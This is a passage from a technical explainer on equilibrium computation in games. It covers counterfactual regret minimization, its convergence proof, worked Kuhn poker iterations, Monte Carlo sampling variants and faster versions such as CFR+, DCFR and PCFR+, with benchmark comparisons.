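| Third | 60.8 million → 0.89 million | 181 s + 410 s, 272 MB | unfinished after an hour | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
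| Seventh | 23.1 million → 0.45 million | 68 s + 21 s, 159 MB | 81 s, 2,086 MB | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Compression shrank the matrices by a factor of 52 to 80. In the seventh endgame it saved no time, because finding the factors took more time than it saved the simplex method, but it still cut memory use to less than a tenth. The interior-point method gained the most, since without compression it ran out of time or memory on all of these endgames.

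The simplex method is more accurate by a factor of a thousand or more, though this overstates its lead on the river. The poker-specific CFR program was built for endgames that start a round earlier, on the turn, and Zhang and Sandholm estimate that a version built for the river would need about a twentieth of the time and memory. CFR would then use roughly a tenth as much memory as the compressed simplex method. But much of CFR's speed here comes from shortcuts that only work in poker, which make it about a thousand times faster. For a game without such shortcuts, the compressed linear program looks like the better choice if it fits in memory.

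CFR improves steadily from the start, so a user can stop it at any point and have a usable strategy. The linear programming solvers start slowly, partly because of the compression, then often overtake CFR before numerical errors stop them. An accuracy of 10⁻⁷ big blinds makes no practical difference in poker, but it is useful in a reference solution for checking other algorithms.

Zhang and Sandholm also adapted a newer linear programming algorithm, by Ian Yen and colleagues, whose memory use is proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients. The number of iterations grows with the square of log(1/ε), so in theory the algorithm combines most of the strengths of both approaches. Its solutions slightly violate the constraints, so an extra step repairs them by setting negative entries to zero and rescaling the probabilities at each information set, working forward from the start of the game.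 In practice, Gurobi's standard methods were consistently faster. The adapted algorithm took 14 seconds on 13-card Leduc poker.

The ninth poker endgame started on the turn, with room for only one more bet or raise. The interior-point method was the fastest linear programming method there, taking 482 seconds after compression and using 1,545 megabytes. The simplex method took 3,241 seconds and used 887 megabytes. The poker-specific CFR program, which was designed for this kind of endgame, used 133 megabytes. In the same total time as the interior-point method, it reached a gap of 10⁻⁶, slightly better than the interior-point method's 3 × 10⁻⁶.

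## How does counterfactual regret minimization work, and why does it converge?

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) finds an equilibrium by playing a game against itself many times. Both players usually start with uniformly random play. After each iteration, the algorithm shifts probability toward the actions that would have done better, and at the end it returns the average of all the strategies it used. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method and used it to solve a simplified version of limit Texas hold'em with about 10¹² states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle.

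CFR works because of a link between regret and equilibrium that holds in every two-player zero-sum game, whatever algorithm chooses the strategies.

### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose two players play the same game *T* times. In round *t*, player 1 uses the realization plan *xₜ* and player 2 uses *yₜ*. Player 1's average regret is how much more player 1 would have earned per round with the best single strategy, used in every round against the same opponent strategies:

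(1/*T*) · max over *x* of Σₜ (*xᵀAyₜ* − *xₜᵀAyₜ*).

For example, the best response to the timid player 2, who bets and calls only with the king, earns 1/6 per hand. If player 1 plays 100 rounds against this opponent and breaks even, player 1's average regret is 1/6. Player 2's regret is defined the same way with the signs reversed.

If both players' average regrets are at most ε, their average strategies *x̄* and *ȳ* form a 2ε-equilibrium. Waugh and Bagnell (2014), in *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation*, give a short proof. For any alternative strategies *x* and *y*, the definition of regret gives

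(1/*T*) Σₜ (*xᵀAyₜ* − *xₜᵀAyₜ*) ≤ ε and (1/*T*) Σₜ (*xₜᵀAyₜ* − *xₜᵀAy*) ≤ ε.

Now add the two inequalities. The payoffs the players actually earned, *xₜᵀAyₜ*, cancel, because whatever one player wins the other loses. The remaining terms are linear in *xₜ* and *yₜ*, so averaging the payoffs over all rounds is the same as taking the payoff of the average strategy:

*xᵀAȳ* − *x̄ᵀAy* ≤ 2ε.

Setting *y* = *ȳ* shows that player 1 cannot gain more than 2ε by switching from *x̄*, and setting *x* = *x̄* shows the same for player 2.

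Choosing *x* and *y* to maximize the left side makes it equal the gap, which is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. The gap is therefore exactly the sum of the two average regrets. Any algorithm that drives both averages to zero converges to equilibrium, and a bound on its regret also bounds how quickly it converges. In games that are not zero-sum, the earned payoffs do not cancel and the proof fails.

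### Regret matching

Regret matching is a rule for keeping regret low in a single repeated decision. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more they would have earned by always choosing that action. In the next round, they choose actions with probabilities proportional to the positive totals. With totals of 3, 1 and −2, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no total is positive, the player picks uniformly at random.

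The idea comes from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), in which players switch away from their current action with probabilities proportional to regret. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that in any game the frequencies of play then converge to the set of correlated equilibria, where no player would gain by ignoring a mediator's recommended action. CFR uses the simpler form described above.

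Regret matching works because each round's new regrets cancel when weighted by the old totals. Suppose two actions have total regrets of 3 and 1, so the player chooses them with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. If their payoffs are then 2 and 6, the player's average payoff is 3. The new regrets are −1 and 3, and 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. This happens whatever the payoffs are, because the player's average payoff uses the same weights.

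As a result, the sum of the squared positive totals grows by no more than the sum of the squared new regrets. In the example it goes from 3² + 1² = 10 to 2² + 4² = 20, an increase of 1² + 3². With *N* actions and payoffs that span a range of Δ, the increase is at most *N*Δ² per round. After *T* rounds the sum is at most *TN*Δ², so no single total can exceed Δ√(*NT*), and the average regret is at most

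Δ√*N* / √*T*.

The opponent's behavior plays no part in this argument, so the bound holds even against an opponent who knows the rule.

### Counterfactual values

CFR runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set, using each action's counterfactual value as its payoff. A player could instead apply regret matching to the normal form, treating every complete plan as one action, but there are far too many plans.

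Take an information set *I* of player 1 and an action *a* there. For every leaf that player 1 can reach by playing *a* at *I*, multiply

- the probability that chance and player 2 make the moves that lead to *I*,
- the probability that the game continues from *a* to that leaf, with everyone following their current strategy, and
- player 1's payoff at the leaf.

The sum of these products is the counterfactual value *v(I, a)*. The counterfactual regret of *a* is *v(I, a)* minus the average of these values over the actions at *I*, weighted by player 1's current probabilities. The value is called "counterfactual" because the products leave out player 1's own probability of reaching *I*, as if player 1 had tried to reach it.

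Leaving out this factor lets the algorithm keep learning about situations the player currently avoids. If player 1 always opens with a bet when holding the king, they never have to respond to a bet with that card, but CFR still computes the values of calling and folding in that situation.

Counterfactual values must include the opponent's probabilities, because these determine which hidden cards are likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) unintentionally illustrates this when it tests fictitious play on Kuhn poker. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly best-responds to the opponent's average strategy. The implementation treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely at every decision, regardless of the betting. It stalled at a gap of about 0.33 and was no closer to equilibrium after 2,000 iterations than after 100.

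Computing counterfactual values takes the same bottom-up pass as computing a best response, except that at the player's own decisions the pass averages the action values under the current strategy instead of taking their maximum.

### The first iteration in Kuhn poker

Suppose both players start by choosing every action with probability 1/2. Player 1 holds the queen, has checked, and faces a bet. Player 2 holds the jack or the king. Each of these deals has probability 1/6 and player 2 bets half the time, so each of the two corresponding nodes has weight 1/12.

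- Folding loses 1 either way and is worth −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6.
- Calling wins 2 from the jack and loses 2 to the king, so it is worth 0.

The current strategy mixes the two equally and is worth −1/12. The regrets are therefore −1/12 for folding and +1/12 for calling.

When player 1 holds the jack and has to open, each of the two possible deals has a weight of 1/6, since only chance has acted so far.

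- After a bet, player 2 folds half the time and calls half the time, so player 1 averages (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2. The counterfactual value is 2 × 1/6 × (−1/2) = −1/6.
- After a check, player 1 loses 1 if player 2 also checks. If player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls with equal probability and loses 1.5 on average. The value is 2 × 1/6 × (−1.25) = −5/12.

The current strategy has value −7/24, so the regrets are −1/8 for checking and +1/8 for betting. Only betting has positive total regret, so in the next iteration player 1 always bets the jack.

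The same calculation for player 1's other decisions gives the table below.

| Player 1's decision | Value of checking or folding | Value of betting or calling | Regret for betting or calling | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, opening | −5/12 | −1/6 | +1/8 | always bet |
| Queen, opening | −1/12 | 1/6 | +1/8 | always bet |
| King, opening | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/8 | always bet |
| Jack, facing a bet | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/12 | always fold |
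| Queen, facing a bet | −1/6 | 0 | +1/12 | always call |
| King, facing a bet | −1/6 | 1/3 | +1/4 | always call |

With two actions and equal probabilities, the regret for the other action is always the same number with the opposite sign.

### Why the output is the average strategy

The strategy in the last column is poor. Player 1 now bets every card, including the queen, which no equilibrium strategy bets as an opening move. Player 2 can fold the jack and call with the other two cards, which earns 1/3 per hand, compared with the game's value to player 2 of 1/18.

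The second iteration moves player 1 back toward checking the jack. Player 2's regrets have also changed, so player 2 now calls with the queen and the king and always bets after a check. Betting the jack therefore loses 2 against either card, for a counterfactual value of −2/3, while checking and then folding is worth −1/3. The total regret for checking rises by 1/3, from −1/8 to 5/24, and the total for betting stays at 1/8, or 3/24. So in the third iteration, player 1 bets the jack with probability 3/8.

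So the probability of bluffing with the jack goes from 1/2 to 1 to 3/8. Such swings are typical. When player 2 plays their equilibrium strategy, bluffing and checking are equally good with the jack, so player 1 can't learn the right frequency from their payoffs. Player 1's regrets shift only when player 2 deviates from that strategy, and by then player 1 has often overshot the right frequency. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) notes that the current strategies do not converge to an equilibrium in most variants of CFR.

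The proof that low regret leads to equilibrium concerns only the average strategies, and it averages realization plans. For behavior strategies, this means weighting each iteration by the player's own probability of reaching the information set in that iteration:

average probability of *a* at *I* = Σₜ (own probability of reaching *I* in iteration *t*) × (probability of *a* in iteration *t*) / Σₜ (own probability of reaching *I* in iteration *t*).

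The weights matter after only two iterations. In the first, player 1 with the king checks half the time and calls a bet half the time. In the second, player 1 never checks but would always call after checking. The plain average of the calling probabilities is 3/4, but the correct average is 1/2 because the second strategy never reaches the calling decision and so gets zero weight.

### The algorithm step by step

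The original algorithm stores a total regret and a strategy total for each action at each information set. Both start at zero, and the algorithm uses the strategy total to compute the average strategy.

1. At each information set, compute the current strategy from the total regrets by regret matching.
2. Walk through the whole tree. On the way down, keep track of the probabilities with which player 1, player 2 and chance bring the game to each node. On the way back up, compute the counterfactual values.
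3. Add each action's counterfactual regret to its total regret.
4. Add to each action's strategy total the player's own probability of reaching the information set times the current probability of the action.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for *T* iterations. At the end, divide each strategy total by the sum of the strategy totals at its information set. The results form the average strategy.

Each iteration takes time proportional to the size of the game tree. Memory grows only with the number of sequences, and for Kuhn poker the algorithm stores 48 numbers.

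An implementation can also skip any part of the tree that the opponent's current strategy never reaches, since every counterfactual value there is zero. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009) found that in a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, the first iteration visited 142 million nodes and some later ones only 5 million. They attribute the drop to players abandoning bad actions after an iteration or two.

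### Why small regrets at each decision are enough

Each copy of regret matching controls regret at its own information set only. It isn't obvious that this also controls the player's regret in the whole game, since the best alternative strategy might change many decisions at once. The central theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues settles the matter. A player's total regret is at most the sum, over all their information sets, of the largest counterfactual regret at that set, counting negative values as zero:

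*R* ≤ Σ over *I* of *R⁺(I)*.

Kroer proves this by working up from the end of the game. The subtree regret at an information set *I* is how much more the player could have earned, in counterfactual value, with the best fixed choices at *I* and at all of their later decisions. If the player has no decisions after *I*, the subtree regret is the regret at *I*.

If there are later decisions, the best fixed plan can differ from what the player did both at *I* and afterwards. Changing the action at *I* while keeping the later strategies gains at most the regret at *I*. Changing the later strategies too gains at most the subtree regrets of the information sets that come directly after the chosen action. Hence

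subtree regret at *I* ≤ regret at *I* + the maximum over actions *a* of the summed subtree regrets directly after *a*.

Applying this inequality repeatedly from the start of the game gives a sum of regrets at individual information sets. Replacing negative terms with zero, and including the information sets that the best plan doesn't reach, cannot make the sum smaller.

We can check this bound on the first iteration in Kuhn poker. Player 1's best response to uniform play earns 1/2 per hand, and uniform play earns 1/8, so the total regret is 3/8. The positive regrets are 1/8 for each of the three opening decisions and 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4 for the others. They sum to 19/24, which is greater than 3/8, as the bound requires.

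The proof needs perfect recall because it treats a player's information sets as a tree in which each set follows exactly one earlier action. Perfect recall also keeps the player's own earlier choices from affecting which action is best at *I*, as in the best-response pass.

Suppose again that player 1 forgets the card after checking. When player 2 bets, player 1 should fold if they usually check the jack, and call if they usually check the king. The best action now depends on player 1's own opening strategy, so changing both decisions together can gain more than the sum of the separate regrets, and the guarantee no longer holds. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) still used CFR on a version of poker in which players forget earlier information, because this makes the game much smaller and had worked well in practice.

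### How many iterations it takes

At each information set, regret matching keeps the average regret below Δ√|*A*|/√*T*, where |*A*| is the largest number of actions at any of the player's decisions and Δ is the range of payoffs in the game. Adding this up over the player's |*I*| information sets gives the original bound on the average regret:

Δ|*I*|√|*A*| / √*T*.

To guarantee an ε-equilibrium, it is enough for both average regrets to be at most ε/2. If the players have the same number of information sets and actions, this takes

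*T* = 4Δ²|*I*|²|*A*| / ε²

iterations, which is where the hundredfold increase per decimal digit comes from.

In Kuhn poker the payoffs run from −2 to 2, so Δ is 4, and each player has six information sets with two actions each. For a gap of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 million iterations. Lanctot and colleagues tightened the bound by replacing |*I*| with a number *M*, which lies between √|*I*| and |*I*|. *M* is the sum of the square roots of the group sizes when a player's information sets are grouped by that player's own earlier actions, ignoring cards. In Kuhn poker, *M* is 2√3 ≈ 3.5 for player 1 and √6 ≈ 2.4 for player 2, which lowers the figure to about 11 million.

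In practice CFR needs far fewer iterations than the bound allows. Rawat's implementation first got below a gap of 0.01 after 930 iterations. The gap was back up to 0.013 at iteration 1,000, but over the longer run it shrank at roughly the rate the bound predicts, from 0.047 after 100 iterations to 0.009 after 2,000.

Waugh and Bagnell attribute CFR's good performance to self-play, in which both players change their strategies gradually, making the problem easier for each of them. The bound covers the worst case, in which the opponent can change strategy abruptly. They note that when CFR plays against an opponent who best-responds in every iteration, its progress is more erratic and closer to the bound. Newer variants that accumulate the totals differently are faster still.

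### Sampling parts of the tree

Even a single pass through a large tree may take too long, so Zinkevich and colleagues sampled the cards in their poker experiments. They had grouped similar hands, which reduced the game to 1.65 × 10¹² states. Each iteration drew one combination of hand groups for the two players and updated only the decisions that could arise from it. An iteration therefore covered only 18,496 states, and a single processor core could run about 750 iterations per second.

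After 2 billion iterations, which took almost 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability within the simplified game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. Exploitability was already below 13 thousandths after 200 million iterations, when the algorithm had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. Zinkevich and colleagues also found that the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of information sets, while the original bound would allow it to grow with the square of that number.

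Sampling cards helps only when chance accounts for much of the tree's size. Lanctot and colleagues generalized the idea as Monte Carlo CFR. Each iteration visits only a randomly chosen set of leaves and divides each leaf's contribution to the counterfactual values by the probability of choosing that leaf. A leaf chosen in one iteration out of 50 counts 50 times as much when it is chosen. On average, every leaf contributes exactly what it would in a full pass, so the estimated regrets are unbiased.

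Outcome sampling is the extreme case and plays out a single hand per iteration. Ponsen and colleagues work through an example on Kuhn poker, starting from uniform play. Player 1 gets the king and bets, and player 2 folds the queen. This sequence has probability 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24. The leaf contributes 1/6 × 1/2 × 1 to the value of betting the king, and dividing by 1/24 gives an estimate of 2. The estimate for checking is 0, because the algorithm sampled no leaf after a check. The current strategy's estimated value is therefore 1, and the regrets are +1 for betting and −1 for checking.

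The true regret for betting the king is only 1/8. The table lists every estimate that the first iteration could produce.

| What happens in the sampled hand | Probability | Estimated regret for betting the king |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has the king; bet, fold | 1/12 | +1 |
| Player 1 has the king; bet, call | 1/12 | +2 |
| Player 1 has the king; check, check | 1/12 | −1 |
| Player 1 has the king; check, bet, fold | 1/24 | +1 |
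| Player 1 has the king; check, bet, call | 1/24 | −2 |
| Player 1 has another card | 2/3 | 0 |

The probability-weighted average of these estimates is exactly 1/8, although no single estimate is close to it. Sampling makes each iteration fast but the estimates noisy, and the noise grows when the sampled leaf is unlikely, because the algorithm then divides by a small number. Outcome sampling therefore has to mix in some random exploration so that every leaf has a reasonable chance of being sampled. Lanctot and colleagues found that choosing a uniformly random action 60 percent of the time worked well in their experiments.

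Sampling one hand at a time is not enough to find an equilibrium. Monte Carlo tree search also plays out one hand at a time, but it estimates the value of an action by its average reward. In Ponsen and colleagues' experiments on Kuhn poker, outcome sampling learned an equilibrium, while tree search settled on strategies that did not form an equilibrium.

External sampling is a compromise that updates one player at a time, sampling the moves of chance and the opponent but trying all of that player's own actions. In Kuhn poker, a pass for player 1 visits two or three of the 30 leaves. The probability of sampling a leaf equals the probability that chance and the opponent contribute to reaching it. This probability is also a factor in the counterfactual value, so the two cancel. The estimate therefore involves no division by small numbers, and estimated payoffs stay within the range of the game's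 actual payoffs.

Lanctot and colleagues measured the time per iteration on four games with between 22 and 98 million nodes.

| Game | Full CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker with a 500-card deck | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 7 cards each | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Tic-tac-toe with hidden moves | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| A pursuit game in the dark | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

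The sampling versions need more iterations, so the fair way to compare them with full CFR is by total nodes visited. In Goofspiel, external sampling and outcome sampling both reached a gap of 0.5 after a few million nodes, while full CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling clearly beat full CFR in every game except tic-tac-toe. Outcome sampling was the best method in Goofspiel but did worse than full CFR in tic-tac-toe.

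External sampling also has a better regret bound than outcome sampling. With probability at least 1 − *p*, its average regret is at most (1 + √(2/*p*)) times the bound for full CFR, a factor that does not depend on the game. In games where both players make about equally many decisions, the number of nodes each iteration visits is only about the square root of the total. The bound for outcome sampling has an additional factor of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any leaf. In Kuhn poker with uniform sampling, δ is 1/48, so guaranteeing the same regret takes 48² = 2,304 times as many iterations as it would without this factor.

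These bounds get very loose when *p*, the permitted chance of failure, is small. Lowering *p* from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the factor 1 + √(2/*p*) from about 15 to about 1,400. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, showed that sampling adds an error term proportional to √(log(1/*p*)/*T*), which grows by a factor of only 1.7 over the same range. For external sampling, the term added to the gap is 4Δ√(2 log(1/*p*)/*T*), which does not depend on the number of information sets.

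Their proof treats the accumulated difference between true and estimated regret like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Because the estimates are unbiased, the expected change at each iteration is zero, and standard results on such processes limit how far the total can drift. The argument uses nothing specific to CFR, so it works for any regret-minimizing algorithm with bounded, unbiased estimates.

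Farina and colleagues also proposed a better way to explore in outcome sampling. Their balanced strategy gives each of a player's sequences a probability of at least one over the number of nonempty sequences, so the error term grows only in proportion to the total number of sequences. They also tested external and outcome sampling with two other regret-minimizing algorithms. With external sampling, one of the two matched or beat Monte Carlo CFR in most of the games, though only with the best of four step sizes. With outcome sampling, Monte Carlo CFR usually did better, and it has no step size to tune.

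## Why do newer versions of counterfactual regret minimization run so much faster?

The faster versions of CFR still traverse the game tree and compute counterfactual values. They differ from the original in how they add up regrets, how they average strategies, and whether the two players update together or in turn. Each iteration takes about as long as before, so nearly all the speedup comes from needing fewer iterations.

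### Clipping regrets at zero

Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, changed all three at once. The change to the regrets is the simplest. After each iteration, CFR+ replaces every negative total with zero:

new total = max(0, old total + new regret).

The next strategy is still proportional to the totals.

To see why this helps, suppose a player chooses between actions A and B 200 times. A pays 1 and B pays 0 for the first 100 rounds, and then the payoffs swap. In poker, B could be calling with a mediocre hand, which becomes profitable once the opponent starts bluffing.

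With ordinary regret matching, the player mixes equally in round 1, which leaves regret totals of 1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. The player then always picks A, and B's total falls by 1 per round, reaching −99.5 after round 100. When the payoffs swap, B's total rises by 1 per round, so the player keeps picking A for another 100 rounds before B's total becomes positive.

With clipping, B's total is 0 after round 100. After round 101, B's total is 1 and A's is 1/2, so the player picks B with probability 2/3 in round 102 and with probability 1 from round 103 on.

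Ordinary regret matching still meets its guarantee here. The player earns 99.5 over the 200 rounds and would have earned 100 by always playing A or always playing B, so the total regret is only 1/2. The player who clips earns about 198. Both players have low regret despite this large difference in earnings, which is one reason regret bounds are a poor guide to speed.

Clipping also keeps the same bound on average regret. A clipped total is never lower than the true total regret, and the new regrets still sum to zero when weighted by the clipped totals, because the player's probabilities are proportional to those totals.

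### Favoring later strategies

The original CFR gives every iteration the same weight in the average strategy. Early strategies are often poor (in Kuhn poker, player 1 bets every card in the second iteration), and their influence fades slowly. CFR+ ignores the first *d* iterations and then gives iteration *t* a weight of *t* − *d*. With *d* = 0 and 1,000 iterations, the second iteration makes up about four millionths of the average instead of a thousandth.

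This kind of averaging is safe for CFR+, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* points out that the proof doesn't carry over to plain CFR. In the example with A and B, the average regret of ordinary regret matching after 200 rounds is 0.0025 with equal weights. If round *t* has weight *t*, the average regret is about 0.5, because the 100 rounds in which B was better count for much more than the 100 in which it was worse. Clipping prevents this by keeping a large negative total from building up and offsetting a long run of later losses.

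Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, proved that CFR+ converges when it averages the strategies from each iteration *t* using any weights that never decrease. Their bound is never better than the one for equal weights, and is about twice as large for weights of *t* and three times as large for *t*². But in their experiments, *t*² was faster than *t*.

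Tammelin compared CFR+ with a version of CFR that also updated the players in turn, so the comparison isolates the combined effect of clipping and weighted averaging. On one-card poker with various deck sizes, CFR+ needed less than a tenth as many iterations to bring exploitability below a thousandth of a bet per hand. The difference was similar on a part of no-limit Texas hold'em that starts after the first betting round and allows three bet sizes.

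### Updating the players in turn

In the original algorithm, both players update against each other's previous strategies. With alternating updates, player 1 updates first, and player 2 then updates against player 1's new strategy.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, measured how much alternation matters. Both versions in their comparison clip regrets and use weights of *t*. Each ran for 20,000 iterations on matrix games and 10,000 on game trees.

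| Games | Gap with simultaneous updates, relative to alternating |
|---|---|
| 47 matrix games (median) | 41 times as large |
| Kuhn poker | 119 times |
| Leduc poker | 321 times |
| Liar's dice, 8,177 nodes | 8 times |
| Liar's dice, 51,176 nodes | 5 times |
| Liar's dice, 294,877 nodes | 3 times |

Part of the explanation is an exact formula. With simultaneous updates, the gap is the sum of the two players' average regrets, because the payoffs the players actually earned cancel. With alternating updates, player 1's regret uses the payoff of the old strategy *xₜ* against *yₜ*, while player 2's uses the payoff of the new strategy *xₜ₊₁*. These do not cancel, and the difference between them stays in the formula:

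gap = player 1's average regret + player 2's average regret − Δ.

Here Δ is the average amount by which player 1's update improves the payoff against player 2's current strategy. It is unrelated to the payoff range, which has the same symbol. The formula requires player 1's average to start from the second strategy.

Burch and colleagues found this relation for equal weights in 2019 and proved that Δ is never negative. Li and Huang extended it to other weights and calculated the size of each improvement. If an update clips nothing, the improvement is the sum of the squared new regrets divided by the sum of the new totals. In the earlier regret-matching example, where payoffs of 2 and 6 give new regrets of −1 and 3, the totals go from 3 and 1 to 2 and 4. The payoff against the same opponent rises from 3 to 14/3, an improvement of 5/3, which equals (1 + 9)/6.

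On the 47 matrix games, Δ typically accounted for a factor of about 4 in the speedup. Smaller regrets accounted for a factor of about 8, but no theorem guarantees that the regrets will be smaller. It is also unknown whether alternation with clipped regrets has a faster worst-case rate.

The usual informal explanation is that alternation works like a perfect prediction, since player 2 sees player 1's next strategy. Li and Huang tested this with a version in which player 2 gets the same fresh information but uses it only to choose the next strategy, without adding it to the running totals. Its median gap was 33 times as large as with true alternation. Keeping half of the fresh information in the totals brought the median gap within a factor of 1.65 of true alternation's, whereas replacing 1 percent of the fresh information with old information made the gap 2.6 times as large.

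A conditional theorem covers a family of two-by-two games. If player 2's strategy under alternation always stays at least a fixed distance from the pure strategies, then the predictive version's strategy either eventually stops visiting pure strategies or returns to them infinitely often, each time at least a constant distance from the alternating one. In all 60 games tested, the alternating strategy kept its distance and the predictive one kept returning to pure strategies, but neither pattern has been proved to continue forever. The theorem is therefore evidence that the two methods behave differently, but it does not prove that alternation is faster.

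### Discounting old regrets

Clipping removes large negative regret totals but leaves large positive ones unchanged. Brown and Sandholm give an example with three actions whose payoffs are 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration plays each action with equal probability, for an average payoff of −333,333, so the first two actions start with regret totals of 333,333 and 333,334. The second action's payoff is higher by 1 per iteration, but CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to play it with probability 1. Weighting the regrets of iteration *t* by *t* reduces this to 970 iterations.

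This weighting is called linear CFR, and it is one member of a family called discounted CFR (DCFR). Before adding the regrets of iteration *t* + 1, DCFR multiplies

- each positive total by *t*^α / (*t*^α + 1),
- each negative total by *t*^β / (*t*^β + 1), and
- the totals for the average strategy by (*t*/(*t* + 1))^γ.

Brown and Sandholm recommend α = 1.5, β = 0 and γ = 2. With β = 0, the algorithm halves negative totals in every iteration. In the example with A and B, B's total would level off at −2 instead of falling to −99.5, and the player would switch to B two rounds after the payoffs swap. The algorithm also shrinks positive totals, but soon only slightly. It multiplies them by 1/2 at *t* = 1, by 8/9 at *t* = 4 and by 1000/1001 at *t* = 100. Setting all three parameters to 1 gives linear CFR.

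Brown and Sandholm tested discounted CFR (DCFR) and linear CFR on four no-limit Texas hold'em endgames from Libratus, for 32,768 iterations, and on five-card Goofspiel, for 8,192. DCFR did at least as well as CFR+ on every game, usually beating it by a factor of 2 or 3 on the poker endgames and performing almost identically on Goofspiel. Linear CFR did best in the two endgames where the pot was only $500 but players could still lose up to $20,000, so some mistakes were very costly. It did poorly on Goofspiel, and it fell behind CFR+ over very long runs. Combining linear CFR with clipping negative regrets to zero was worse than using either one alone.

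Discounting also speeds up CFR with sampling (Monte Carlo CFR), but the changes in CFR+ do not. Brown and Sandholm divided sampled runs into periods of 10 million visited nodes and multiplied all totals by *n*/(*n* + 1) after the *n*th period. Across 100 runs on each of two endgames, this converged faster than ordinary Monte Carlo CFR, especially in the endgame where mistakes lose more.

### Predicting the next regret

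Payoffs often change little from one iteration to the next, so the last iteration's payoffs are a reasonable forecast of the next ones. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, built this into CFR+. Their algorithm, predictive CFR+ (PCFR+), works as follows at each decision:

1. Compute the regrets that the last payoffs would produce again, measured against the last strategy.
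2. Add them temporarily to the clipped totals, and choose the next strategy in proportion to the result, counting negative values as zero.
3. Discard the forecast. When the real payoffs arrive, add the real regrets to the totals and clip as usual.

After round 101 in the example, the totals are 1/2 for A and 1 for B. The forecast adds another 1 to B, so the player picks B with probability 4/5 in round 102, compared with 2/3 without the forecast. The regret bound for this rule is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared prediction errors, so accurate forecasts keep regret low.

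PCFR+ also uses alternating updates and weights the strategy from iteration *t* by *t*² when averaging. Farina and colleagues compared it with CFR+, linear CFR and DCFR on 18 games.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Battleship, pursuit-evasion | PCFR+ has a gap 3–6 orders of magnitude smaller after 500 iterations, about 10 orders after 2,000 |
| Goofspiel | PCFR+ ahead by half to one order of magnitude |
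| Liar's dice | PCFR+ about level with DCFR |
| Kuhn poker | PCFR+ fastest |
| Leduc poker | DCFR fastest, PCFR+ slightly ahead of CFR+ |
| Poker river endgame | DCFR fastest, PCFR+ about level with CFR+ |

The ranking of the older methods also depends on the game. DCFR is faster than CFR+ on the larger poker games but often slower elsewhere, so someone who tested only on poker would pick the wrong algorithm for most of the other games. The best averaging weights vary too, since *t*² made CFR+ slower on everything except poker and liar's dice.

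Forecast accuracy explains much of the pattern. The forecasts quickly became extremely accurate in Battleship and pursuit-evasion. Their average error was around 10⁻⁵ in Goofspiel and around 10⁻³ in the river endgame, where they barely helped.

Li and Huang similarly found that adding prediction to alternation helped much more on matrix games than on liar's dice. On the matrix games, alternation alone cut the median gap by a factor of about 40, prediction alone by about 260, and both together by about 8,000. On the 51,176-node version of liar's dice, alternation alone reached an exploitability of 6.8 × 10⁻⁸, and adding prediction lowered it by only 1 percent. On the largest version, adding prediction made exploitability 13 percent worse.

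### Proven rates and measured speed

For years, no theory explained any of these gains. The proven bounds for CFR+, DCFR and PCFR+ all shrink in proportion to 1/√*T*, like the bound for the original CFR, and the bounds for CFR+ and DCFR have worse constants. In practice, CFR+ and its successors often converge faster than 1/*T*.

A better proven rate does not guarantee a faster algorithm in practice either. *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Farina, Brown and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version of CFR proven to converge faster than 1/√*T*, with a rate of 1/*T*^(3/4). On poker endgames from Libratus, it was faster than the original CFR but slower than DCFR, which has a worse proven rate.

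The pessimistic bounds partly reflect real behavior, since PCFR+ with simultaneous updates slows to about 1/√*T* on one three-by-three game. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, trace this to the regret totals, which can shrink under PCFR+. When the totals are small, each new regret changes a player's strategy a lot, which makes that player harder for the opponent to predict. Their modified algorithm, IR-PCFR+, never lets the sum of the squared totals shrink, and one version has a proven rate of 1/*T* on such games.

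They compared it with DCFR, PCFR+ and an adaptive form of gradient descent on six games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, Goofspiel and Battleship. No algorithm was best on every game. Most of the others overtook DCFR when the runs continued to high precision, and DCFR kept a slight lead only on Leduc poker. Alternation still helped, though much less for the two new algorithms than for PCFR+. DCFR and PCFR+ also needed less computation per iteration.

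### Schedules, and variants found by a language model

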